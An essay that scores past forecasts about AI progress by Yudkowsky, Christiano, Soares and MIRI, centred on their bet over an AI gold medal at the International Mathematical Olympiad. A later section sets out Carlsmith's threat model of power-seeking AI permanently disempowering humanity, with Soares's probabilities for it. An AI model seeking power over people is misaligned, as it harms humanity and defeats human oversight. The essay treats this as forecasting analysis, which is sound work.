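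Two things make the pattern look stronger than it is. The results in programming and mathematics mostly come from the same family of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The table also leaves out tasks that AI has started but not finished, so any task in it that AI began after 2021 must have taken less than six years. Google launched its free translator in 2006, for example, and twenty years later the best human translators of novels probably still do better work.

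The forecast was right about direction, but Yudkowsky deserves little credit over Christiano for it, because Christiano said that reaching the top would take "years rather than decades" on all the tasks they were discussing. Christiano offered to estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medalist. Yudkowsky worried that somebody would collect past intervals of this kind and that Christiano would simply predict that they would keep shrinking. He later imagined the argument that would follow, in which he would have to protest that "that is MY trend" and Christiano would reply that anyone may follow a trend.

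He had a point, because a forecaster should get some credit for seeing a pattern before others have measured it. He could have claimed that credit by writing down an interval for MATH before Christiano did.

### Christiano's five-year forecast

Christiano was more willing to be specific. In November 2021 he predicted that in five years, scaled-up models would still be below human level at reasoning, learning new skills and automating research. He was clearly wrong about reasoning, as AI's mathematical proofs show.

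Automated research is harder to judge. He had mentioned both running machine-learning experiments and proposing new ones. On running experiments, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models. On choosing experiments, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight research tasks. The model got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as the best expert attempt on each task.

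AI therefore outperforms skilled people at part of the job but still fails at many ordinary parts of it. That is much better than the "crappy versions" Christiano expected, though it falls short of replacing a researcher. He was right about his example of a new skill, a physical movement, because robots still learn movements far less easily than people do. He could also argue that the forecast covered only methods with "nothing clever" added, and that training models to reason was clever.

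At the same time, he made a bolder guess, giving perhaps a 10% chance that within five years a system would clearly be on course to improve itself without limit, though very slowly. He said the chance would be much higher if somebody made a serious effort. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so 10% looks too low. But no public measure can settle the guess, because the test was whether he and Yudkowsky would both call the system "on track".

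His record on nearer questions was mixed. In the November transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what 2024 would look like, and only Christiano gave numbers:

- He expected written translation in real time to be about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker typing quickly, which was roughly right.
- He guessed that the whole translation business would bring in tens of millions of dollars a year, which was too low, because the German company DeepL alone earned more than that.
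- He gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars. It didn't, for a Brier score of 0.11.
- If Tesla failed, he gave a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would be running in about half of big American cities. It wasn't, for a score of 0.01.

In September 2021 Christiano predicted that shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was happy to use the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison. Instead, by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Yudkowsky had made no counter-prediction, and Christiano had warned him that he could not later claim to have been right.

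### An end that could have started in 2022

While Christiano was giving his five-year forecast, Yudkowsky explained why he was giving so few of his own. He thought the final phase might start in 2022 and everything might be over by 2024, because warning signs that look obvious in retrospect might not look obvious beforehand. When others said it definitely couldn't start in 2022, he would answer, "Starting in 2022 would not surprise me".

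He called this an antiprediction, writing that it sounded bold but only expressed his ignorance. He claimed that nobody could rule out 2022, and the world's survival past 2024 does not refute that.

A forecaster who makes one such remark loses almost no score if the event doesn't happen, but the loss grows if they repeat it every year. Someone who gives a 10% chance of the end in each year from 2022 to 2026 is giving only a 59% chance of surviving all five, and would now be three-quarters of a bit behind someone who thought survival certain. Yudkowsky gave no yearly figure, so nobody can assign him that loss.

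### What one result is worth

Christiano did earn an acknowledged point over EfficientZero, a program released in the fall of 2021 that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky compared this with the 200 million frames he believed DeepMind's MuZero had needed, and suggested such a leap in an important field would falsify Christiano's view. But MuZero had reached a higher level of play with its extra data. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much data as EfficientZero to match it.

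Christiano thought that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was ordinary. He also guessed that DeepMind had not cared much about this measure. Within days DeepMind published similar results in a paper that barely mentioned the measure. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain did not challenge Christiano's view and told him "you win a Bayes point". He added that even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so Christiano should win small amounts of credit most of the time and Yudkowsky should win back more every year or two.

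In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano called updates of this kind "slow going". A made-up example shows why. Suppose Christiano gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. The results would shift the two men's relative weight as follows.

| Events that happen | Chance if Christiano is right | Chance if Yudkowsky is right | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
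| None | 72% | 36% | Christiano, by a factor of 2.0 |
| One | 24% | 39% | Yudkowsky, by a factor of 1.6 |
| Two | 4% | 19% | Yudkowsky, by a factor of 5.3 |

Even if Yudkowsky's 12% is exactly right, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nothing happens and Christiano ends up looking twice as credible. A single bet is even weaker evidence. If the event doesn't happen, Christiano gains a factor of only 1.09, and he would need 27 such results in a row to gain a factor of ten. If it does happen, Yudkowsky gains a factor of three, but he could gain that much by luck.

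Bets about AI are also rarely independent. If a single breakthrough would cause all eight events, the eight bets provide little more evidence than one. A basket would have to mix benchmarks, income and robotics, as Christiano wanted, to be much better than a single question.

### Did Yudkowsky avoid betting?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of avoiding bets. The transcripts partly support this. Christiano offered about ten quantities to bet on and let Yudkowsky name any other. At one point Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know numbers." He asked for a cheap portfolio of bets against smooth trends, then said he might not take it himself. Christiano objected that if their methods agreed about everything before the end, Yudkowsky could not also claim that his had the better record.

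In Yudkowsky's defense, his theory is mostly about what happens after AI passes some threshold, and it gives him no special knowledge of test scores in 2024. He also took some risks that someone trying to avoid all tests would not take. He named developments that would count against him, such as Tesla preparing to build a factory that could fully copy itself, and asked Christiano to do the same. He suggested that they each say roughly what they expected over three years and have someone review it later. He eventually bet on the olympiad, and he had already lost money on AlphaGo.

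This defense would be fair if Yudkowsky had said only that the future is hard to predict. But he also claimed that trends break upward more often than people like Christiano expect, and he could have bet on that without knowing which trend would break. He could have taken Christiano's odds on a few unlikely jumps, as in the example of 12% against 4%, expecting to lose most of the bets. When the jump on MATH came the following June, he had no bet on it and could only point to it afterwards, as he had with AlphaGo and GPT-3.

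## The bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement they could put numbers on, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Each country sends up to six school students to the contest, where they get three problems on each of two days and four and a half hours a day to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), so the score needed for gold is lower when the problems are harder. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

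Researchers had already proposed winning a gold medal as a goal for AI, called the IMO Grand Challenge. In 2021, no program was close to achieving it.

### How Christiano got from 1% to 8%

In an online discussion that November, Yudkowsky wrote that theorem-proving programs might improve quickly if more people worked on them. He suspected the field still needed an enabling trick, as computer Go had needed the search method behind AlphaGo. He "would not be surprised at all" if AI began to solve theorem-proving problems in 2023 and won olympiad gold in 2024.

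Yudkowsky had said he would be unsurprised but hadn't given a probability, so Christiano asked how unsurprised he would be. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky meant only 2%, they should discuss something else. Christiano's estimate for 2024 was about 1%, or perhaps lower. He soon raised it to 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025.

Someone in the discussion mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then. My probability is at least 16%", and said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher. He later said he had seen a Metaculus forecast, thought "lol wut" and doubled it. The exchange shows roughly what probability he has in mind when he says an event would not surprise him. The 16% covered one more contest than his remark about 2024, so he probably meant a little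 less than 16% by that remark.

Yudkowsky may not have disagreed with Metaculus as much as he thought. The Metaculus question was *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), so a secret program would not count. Yudkowsky noticed a similar condition in the challenge's rules, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and dropped it, but he kept his probability at 16%. If Metaculus forecasters thought that only half of the programs able to win gold would be open source, their 8% implied a 16% chance of an AI able to win gold, open source or not. One participant made much the same point at the time.

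Christiano did not care about open source either. He had competed in the olympiad in 2008 and had been relying on his memory of it, so he went through the exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems. A program could also try again every year and would need only one favorable exam. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% estimate and deserved to lose some points for it whatever happened.

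In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved two old olympiad problems, Christiano published new forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He invited Yudkowsky to revise his own forecast over the next few weeks, noting that a higher number would earn Yudkowsky more credit if AI won. Yudkowsky did not give one. After emailing him, Christiano said he would treat the forecast as "16% flat".

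Yudkowsky's rule was that nobody can reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead, so he had also asked whether Christiano would notice in time that gold was within reach. Christiano answered that he would become less confident as programs got closer, and that four years felt fairly short to him. AI won gold three years and eight months later. Christiano's first estimates, 1% and under 4%, nearly ruled out a gold medal, so this is a second case, after the Winograd schemas, that fits Yudkowsky's rule. By the time they made the bet, though, his estimate was 8%, which ruled it out much less firmly.

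### One bit and no money

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet epistemic credit rather than money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would receive one bit, because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If it did not, Christiano would receive about 0.13 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 92/84.

Christiano originally wrote that people should change how much weight they gave the two men by a factor of 2 if Yudkowsky won, or 1.1 if Christiano did. One reader thought 1.05 would be more reasonable than 2, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the formula compares two numbers, while people want to know whose picture of AI is better, and a few hours' thought about a school contest is imperfect evidence of that.

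The bet was also unlikely to provide much evidence about which of them was the better forecaster. If 16% was right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits on average, since he would usually lose a fraction of a bit and occasionally win one bit. If 8% was right, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits. They would have needed about twenty independent bets like it to expect a one-bit difference between their scores.

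Christiano said his own views would change more. He put the chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the world economy) by 2040 at 25%, and said a gold medal might raise it to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depended more on engineering effort and what people chose to work on, and less on slow, smooth scaling.

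Expected changes of mind should average to zero, so these promises also imply changes in the other direction if no AI won gold, though smaller ones because a win was thought unlikely. With an 8% chance of rising to 40%, Christiano's figure for 2040 should have fallen only to 23.7% if no AI won, and his figure for a hard takeoff only to 28.3%.

He said that if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. This reservation later mattered. A bronze or silver medal would not change his mind, and he thought that result much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

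### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind came within a point of gold two years later. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A neural network suggests the next steps in a proof and estimates how much work is left. A search program then tries the promising steps in Lean, and the network learns from the attempts that succeed. For training, the team had used a language model to turn about a million problems written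 in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. When AlphaProof could not solve a contest problem by searching, it generated many easier or related versions and trained on those until it could solve the original.

AlphaProof was too slow for the bet. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several readers complained that the translation of Problem 6 contained the answer, 2, which solvers were supposed to find. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who graded the proofs, explained that AlphaProof had found the answer itself by generating several hundred guesses, ruling out most of them with counterexamples and working on the few that were left.

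Yudkowsky earned nothing from the silver medal under Christiano's terms. The medal fit a route to gold that Christiano had described in 2021. He thought that DeepMind or OpenAI could get an honorable mention and quite possibly a bronze if they tried seriously, and that the publicity would attract a bigger effort to win gold. He also wrote that he would not be too surprised by a bronze one year and a silver or gold the next, depending on luck with the exam problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years.

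AlphaProof also fits Yudkowsky's hunch about a missing trick fairly well. It adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, so the sudden advance came from the kind of search method he had mentioned. But he had meant the comparison loosely, and the programs that won gold a year later worked differently.

### The rules for 2025 and the result

A user of Manifold had opened a market on the bet in 2022, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Its price was 69% soon after the silver medal, and at one point before the result of the 2025 contest it was 45%. Ahead of that contest, Christiano posted the terms on which he would concede:

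- The AI had to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold line. Partial credit would not count.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's three problems.
- Its makers had to choose the software and settings, and have the computers in place, before they saw the problems. They could not run a hundred attempts and report the best one, although the program itself could write many proofs and pick one.
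- The proofs could be in ordinary language or a formal one. People could translate the problems, but not in a way that would help a human contestant.

He would let companies grade their own proofs if the grades looked defensible, and he did not want to quibble over whether a proof earned six points or seven. If nobody disclosed how long a program had run, and its design seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume it had run too long.

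Christiano also said the deadline was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had written that the ability would exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. If a company first tried the 2025 problems in December, success would satisfy only Yudkowsky's version. Christiano said he would have given about 10% for that looser version, in which case Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned him 0.68 bits.

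The students took the exam in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems for 35 points, within the students' time limits and without the internet or other tools. Three former medalists had graded each proof and agreed on the score. Two days later DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, in the article by Luong and Lockhart. Contest officials had graded Gemini's proofs by the same standards as the students' and confirmed that the answers were correct, but they did not examine the system.

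Both models scored 35, the minimum for gold. AFP reported in *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) that five students had perfect scores.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won olympiad gold as a child, warned against taking such announcements at face value. He pointed out that students would also do far better if they had several days, could work as a team and submit only the best solution, or could withdraw quietly when they failed. He would not comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance. Christiano's rules covered most of these problems, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it had followed them. Christiano had anticipated this too. He had promised to give the benefit of the doubt to an attempt made less than a week after the contest, and both announcements came within that week.

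The Manifold price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed that AI had met the terms, and the market resolved to yes. Since the win came in July, the dispute over the deadline no longer mattered.

### Which problem was the hardest?

Christiano's 4% forecast depended on a rule for choosing each year's hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick the problem after seeing the paper, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure. The rule selects Problem 6, but switches to Problem 3 if Problem 6 is geometry, which is relatively easy for computers, or if Problem 6 is algebra and Problem 3 is combinatorics. Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging things, and its olympiad problems often need an idea invented for that particular problem. Christiano expected those to be the hardest for machines.

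| Year | Problem chosen | Reason | Did an AI solve it under contest conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | It is combinatorics | No |
| 2023 | 3 | Problem 6 is geometry | No |
| 2024 | 3 | It is combinatorics and Problem 6 is algebra | No, though DeepMind solved Problem 6 in extra time |
| 2025 | 6 | It is combinatorics | No, though two models solved the other five |

The choice matters most in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five students solved and which Google DeepMind called the hardest in the competition. It did not solve Problem 3, a combinatorics problem. As given in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 Problems* (2024), Problem 3 concerns a list of numbers in which, from some point on, each new number is how many times the previous one has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the numbers in either the odd or the even positions eventually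 repeat in a cycle.

So the rule replaced a problem the AI had solved with one it had not. If Christiano had picked the hardest problem afterwards by counting how many students solved each one, as he would have preferred, his forecast would have held only because of the time limit. The substitution was fair because he had committed to it more than two years earlier, and it did what he had designed it to do. Problem 3 was probably easier than Problem 6 for people, though it was harder for the AI. Glen (2024), a contest official, reports in *Visualising combi, ft. IMO 2024/3* solving Problem 3 in under an hour without paper and being surprised that so few students managed it.

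Under the rule, the 2025 problem was Problem 6, and neither gold-winning model solved it. Christiano's 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 8% would have done only 0.06 bits worse on a logarithmic score. Yudkowsky gave no probability for comparison, although Christiano had offered to bet with him on this as well.

Two readers criticized the forecast in 2022, from opposite sides. A former silver medalist who had helped choose problems for a similar contest thought Christiano's two figures were too close together. This reader argued that a program unable to solve hard combinatorics problems might score 35 on a paper like the one from 2015. AI scored exactly 35 in 2025, by solving every problem except a hard combinatorics one. The other reader thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because a committee that chooses problems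 to be hard for students may pick one that is easy for a machine. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024, a year before any AI won gold, which also gives that argument some support.

Christiano also gave a 20% chance that an AI would solve all six problems if it won gold. The winners solved five, which gives him a Brier score of 0.04. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, since Yudkowsky expects AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, he would have lost 0.68 bits to Christiano, about two-thirds of what he gained on the medal. Yudkowsky never confirmed the guess, so it can't count against him.

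AI systems were soon able to solve hard combinatorics problems. In July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaohongshu reported that its model had scored a perfect 42 at that year's olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also reported a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

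### Who did better, and how well

The table scores the two men's forecasts alongside others from 2022.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −5.44 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −3.64 bits |
| Experts in a forecasting tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | −3.54 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −2.64 bits |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | −1.74 bits |
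| Manifold, after an early trade | 40% | 0.36 | −1.32 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 bit |

Yudkowsky scored exactly one bit better than Christiano. Both scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have, because both thought that AI would probably fail to win gold. Yudkowsky scored better because he gave odds of more than five to one against a gold medal, while Christiano gave odds of more than eleven to one against it.

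One result can't show whether 16% was a good forecast or Yudkowsky should have said 60%, because events with a 16% chance should still happen about one time in six. When a reader suggested an easier version of the bet, to which Yudkowsky might give a probability above 50%, he answered that it would be very hard to find anything within five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%.

Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if Christiano had kept his earlier forecast of 4%. Christiano raised it within a few days in November 2021 after reading old exam papers, which saved him one bit but taught him nothing new about AI. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%. If he privately believed 30% and had written it down, he would have gained 1.9 bits. He was invited to give a higher number but did not, so a scorer can only use 16%.

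### Were the others any better?

Christiano worried from the start that Yudkowsky's view might be the more common one, because he would have preferred to test Yudkowsky on a claim that few other people believed. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano found this plausible, though he guessed that most AI academics would share his own view.

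The best evidence on this comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, a few months after the bet. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in AI or other sources of danger. When the organizers checked the early results in 2025, they found that superforecasters had given an AI gold medal by that year a 2.3% chance and the experts had given it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

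Christiano's 8% was therefore close to the experts' view, and Yudkowsky's 16% was well above it. The superforecasters' figure is more damaging to their reputation, since Yudkowsky beat them by 2.8 bits. If he had been able to repeat their figure, as he said he would on most near-term questions, he would have finished 1.8 bits behind Christiano. The olympiad is a better example than AlphaGo of the failure he accuses them of, since his memory is the only evidence that they got AlphaGo wrong.

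The forecasts were also poor on other AI questions. Across four measures of AI progress, including the MATH test, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Across all the resolved questions, most of which were about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some individuals did better than Yudkowsky. The reader who said 30% in 2022 relied on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought, without a detailed argument. In early 2023 another forecaster bet Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI's predecessor, $500 at even odds that AI would win gold by 2026. The forecaster reasoned that language models were good enough to suggest promising steps in a proof, so a method like AlphaZero's should work for theorems as it had for board games. A commenter on the forecaster's post, *I bet $500 on AI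 winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, put the chance at 30–35%. The bettor had the advantage of an extra year of evidence. The Metaculus median had already moved from 2039 to 2029 by July 2022, within eight months of Yudkowsky's first reply.

The early Manifold prices are weak evidence, although they look even better. One user pushed the market down from 58% to 40% in its first days and expected an easy profit, though the play money would be tied up for years. Another reader remarked that the market had behaved oddly at first. A few people with small stakes can set a price like that, and it might have been near 50% only because nobody had yet bothered to correct it.

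The people who eventually won the medal were also surprised. Alexander Wei, who led the effort at OpenAI, forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked him in his first week at the company when its models would win olympiad gold, and that he thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

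### Luck with the paper

The 2025 exam suited AI, which is one good reason not to make too much of the result. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) applied his ratings to the exam. The five problems that AI solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. Problem 6 was rated 50, a rating only two other problems had received since 2000. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

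AI had solved harder problems before. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that the medal showed improved reliability but little new mathematical ability. Each model could submit only one answer to a problem, and all five answers had to be free of gaps. The models sometimes needed long arguments for things people see at once. On Problem 1, about covering a triangle of points with lines, Chen needed one sentence to show that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller version of the same problem, while the models used paragraphs of algebra.

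Students also do better on an easy paper, which raises the gold cutoff, so an easy paper doesn't necessarily make gold easier to win. The cutoff rose to 35 in 2025, which left the models no room for a mistake, but the paper suited their particular strengths. On an ordinary paper, a model that solved the four easier problems and neither of the hard ones would have scored 28, enough for gold in only three of the ten years up to 2024. With a different set of problems, the same two models might well have missed gold by a few points.

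Christiano can't use this as an excuse, because his 8% was largely the chance that one of the four exams would be easy for machines. Luck went the other way in 2024, when DeepMind missed gold by one point, although its programs took too long to have qualified anyway. Across the two contests, luck did not obviously favor Yudkowsky.

### How much one bit says about AI

Christiano explained in 2022 why he thought the bet would not show very much. He had never worked on theorem proving, so the bet tested an intuition more than a theory. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in the field, so the bet was a poor test of his belief that progress is smooth in crowded industries where a lot of money is at stake. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods.

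In 2025, before he knew the result, Christiano added that he thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard a task is in a field one knows personally. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had been free to choose from everything Christiano was willing to forecast, and had picked the number that looked most wrong to him. This is a fair point about how representative the bet was. If Christiano had given fifty probabilities and Yudkowsky had challenged the worst of them, a loss on that one would be weak evidence about the other forty-nine. But picking out another person's worst estimate is itself a forecasting skill, and Yudkowsky did it quickly, without studying the subject.

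Christiano also said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That is consistent with his 8% forecast, since he should have expected the event only if progress was faster than in about nine out of ten of the futures he imagined. He may have been unlucky, or his whole range of expectations may have been too low, as the tournament results suggest most people's were.

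How the models won gold doesn't clearly support either man's view of takeoff. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reported that a three-person team at OpenAI began its push only a few months before the contest, and a researcher there said that few colleagues had believed in the idea. That resembles Yudkowsky's picture of progress by unexpected tricks. But the team extended methods the whole industry already used, reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, and DeepMind matched its score within two days. Such a short lead is much closer to what Christiano expects of a crowded field.

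Christiano's promised changes of mind should therefore be smaller than the headline figures of 40% and 50%, because his condition was that he would make only part of each change if the gold medal came without the hardest problem. He did not say how large a part, so nobody can check whether he kept the promise exactly.

The tournament offers some evidence about whether a win like this should affect anyone's view of extinction risk. Its organizers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers to their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, so people who predict AI progress well could still be more or less worried about AI than others. The next group of questions, including one on whether AGI has arrived, resolves in 2030.

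## Forecasts by Nate Soares, other colleagues and MIRI itself

Yudkowsky has been reluctant to put numbers on AI catastrophe, but Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has been more willing. In 2021 Soares reviewed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power over people at about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

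### Soares against Carlsmith

Carlsmith broke the danger into steps, three in his shortest version. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power over people would bring, and beats the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion. Second, making such AI safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but looks attractive to use. Third, the power-seeking versions permanently disempower humanity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) gave these steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

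Soares thought even 77% was a little low because of the multi-stage fallacy, in which splitting an argument into more steps makes it seem less likely. A cautious person who gives each step about 50% will reach 12.5% for any three-step argument and 1.6% for any six-step one. Soares argued that later steps often deserve very high probabilities, since whatever made the early steps come true is probably still present. When he gave his own probabilities for Carlsmith's six-step version, his overall estimate fell to 69%. Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have separate parts, and that three steps was close to the minimum for this one.

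If humanity is still in charge in 2070, Soares's 77% will have a Brier score of 0.59 and Carlsmith's 5% a score of 0.0025. On the logarithmic score, Carlsmith will be two bits ahead. The first step is a fairer test because people could still be alive to score it whether or not it happens. Carlsmith gave it 65%, so Soares gains 0.4 bits if such AI arrives by 2070 and loses 1.2 bits if it doesn't. This step may resolve early, since AI agents already make plans and AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so someone could argue that it has nearly happened.

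Soares summed up his view of the timing as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith said he was open to a bet but wanted to work out his own view first. The review contains several other statements that events could support or contradict.

| Soares's statement in 2021 | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News that some group is on the brink of AGI would not shock him; it could take 2 years, 10 or 20 | None | An antiprediction, so it cannot miss |
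| Good theorem proving and good programming are "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" | None, but soon by implication | Good theorem proving is here; people dispute whether AGI is |
| The world will not stop gain-of-function research | None | Right so far |
| The world will not build and maintain the means to make vaccines fast | None | Mixed |
| Society will waste any warning it gets from an AI disaster | After such a disaster | Not yet tested |

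The remark about theorem proving is the most useful of these. Soares was arguing that skeptics could no longer name a clear obstacle between current AI and AGI, since the abilities they might name would arrive only at the end. When Carlsmith questioned this, Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, but still thought that certain kinds of theorem proving, which he didn't specify, would come "just before the end". Most people would probably count AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI follows within a year or two, the remark will look very good. If AI goes on proving famous theorems for a decade while failing at ordinary office work, Soares will have been wrong about what theorem proving requires.

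Gain-of-function experiments make a virus or bacterium more infectious or more deadly in order to study it. Soares offered a bet that even COVID-19 would not lead the world to ban them, answering his own question with "lol no". The United States suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in May 2025, but there is no worldwide ban. He was less clearly right about vaccines, because several countries built new factories for them after the pandemic. However, the US health department canceled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design, in August 2025.

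In his argument about AI, Soares used these forecasts as evidence that governments would not respond well to a warning. Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly convincing, so Soares earns little credit over him for it. They disagreed more about what would follow an AI disaster that killed, say, 50 million people. Carlsmith expected research bans and threats of war against countries that kept building. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds but predicted it would not happen, because AI able to do that much damage could very probably kill everyone.

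Soares may also have bet on AI in the stock market. In the September 2021 talks, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he had bought shares in AI companies, and that their steady rise should be surprising on Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky answered that he believed Soares had bought some too. Nobody has published the companies, dates or amounts. Any purchase could have been very profitable if it included Nvidia. But a profit would show only that Soares expected AI to become more valuable than investors thought, which Christiano also expected.

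### MIRI's forecasts about its own research

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its researchers had moved toward earlier dates for AGI, partly because of AlphaGo. They disagreed with one another, but on average they gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still gave a "medium-to-high" probability to no AGI by then. The change was in the right direction, since most forecasters have moved the same way. If AGI arrives before 2035, MIRI's forecast will have been slightly wrong, but nobody will be able to measure the error because MIRI gave no number.

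The same post contains some of MIRI's few forecasts in a numbered series. Soares predicted how much public progress MIRI would make in five areas of research, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI had made similar forecasts for the two previous years. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) lists those forecasts beside the grades MIRI later gave itself.

| Area | 2015: forecast, result | 2016: forecast, result | 2017: forecast, result |
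|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and by an agent that is part of the world it studies | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| How an agent can trust a smarter successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Tolerance of errors in an AI's design | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Telling an AI what people value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, and the average error was 0.9 points. Guessing 3 every time would have given an average error of 1.1, so the forecasts contained some information, but not much. For 2016 and 2017, repeating the previous year's grade would have given an average error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the forecasts. MIRI also graded its own work. Still, few research groups publish such forecasts, and MIRI reported its misses along with its hits.

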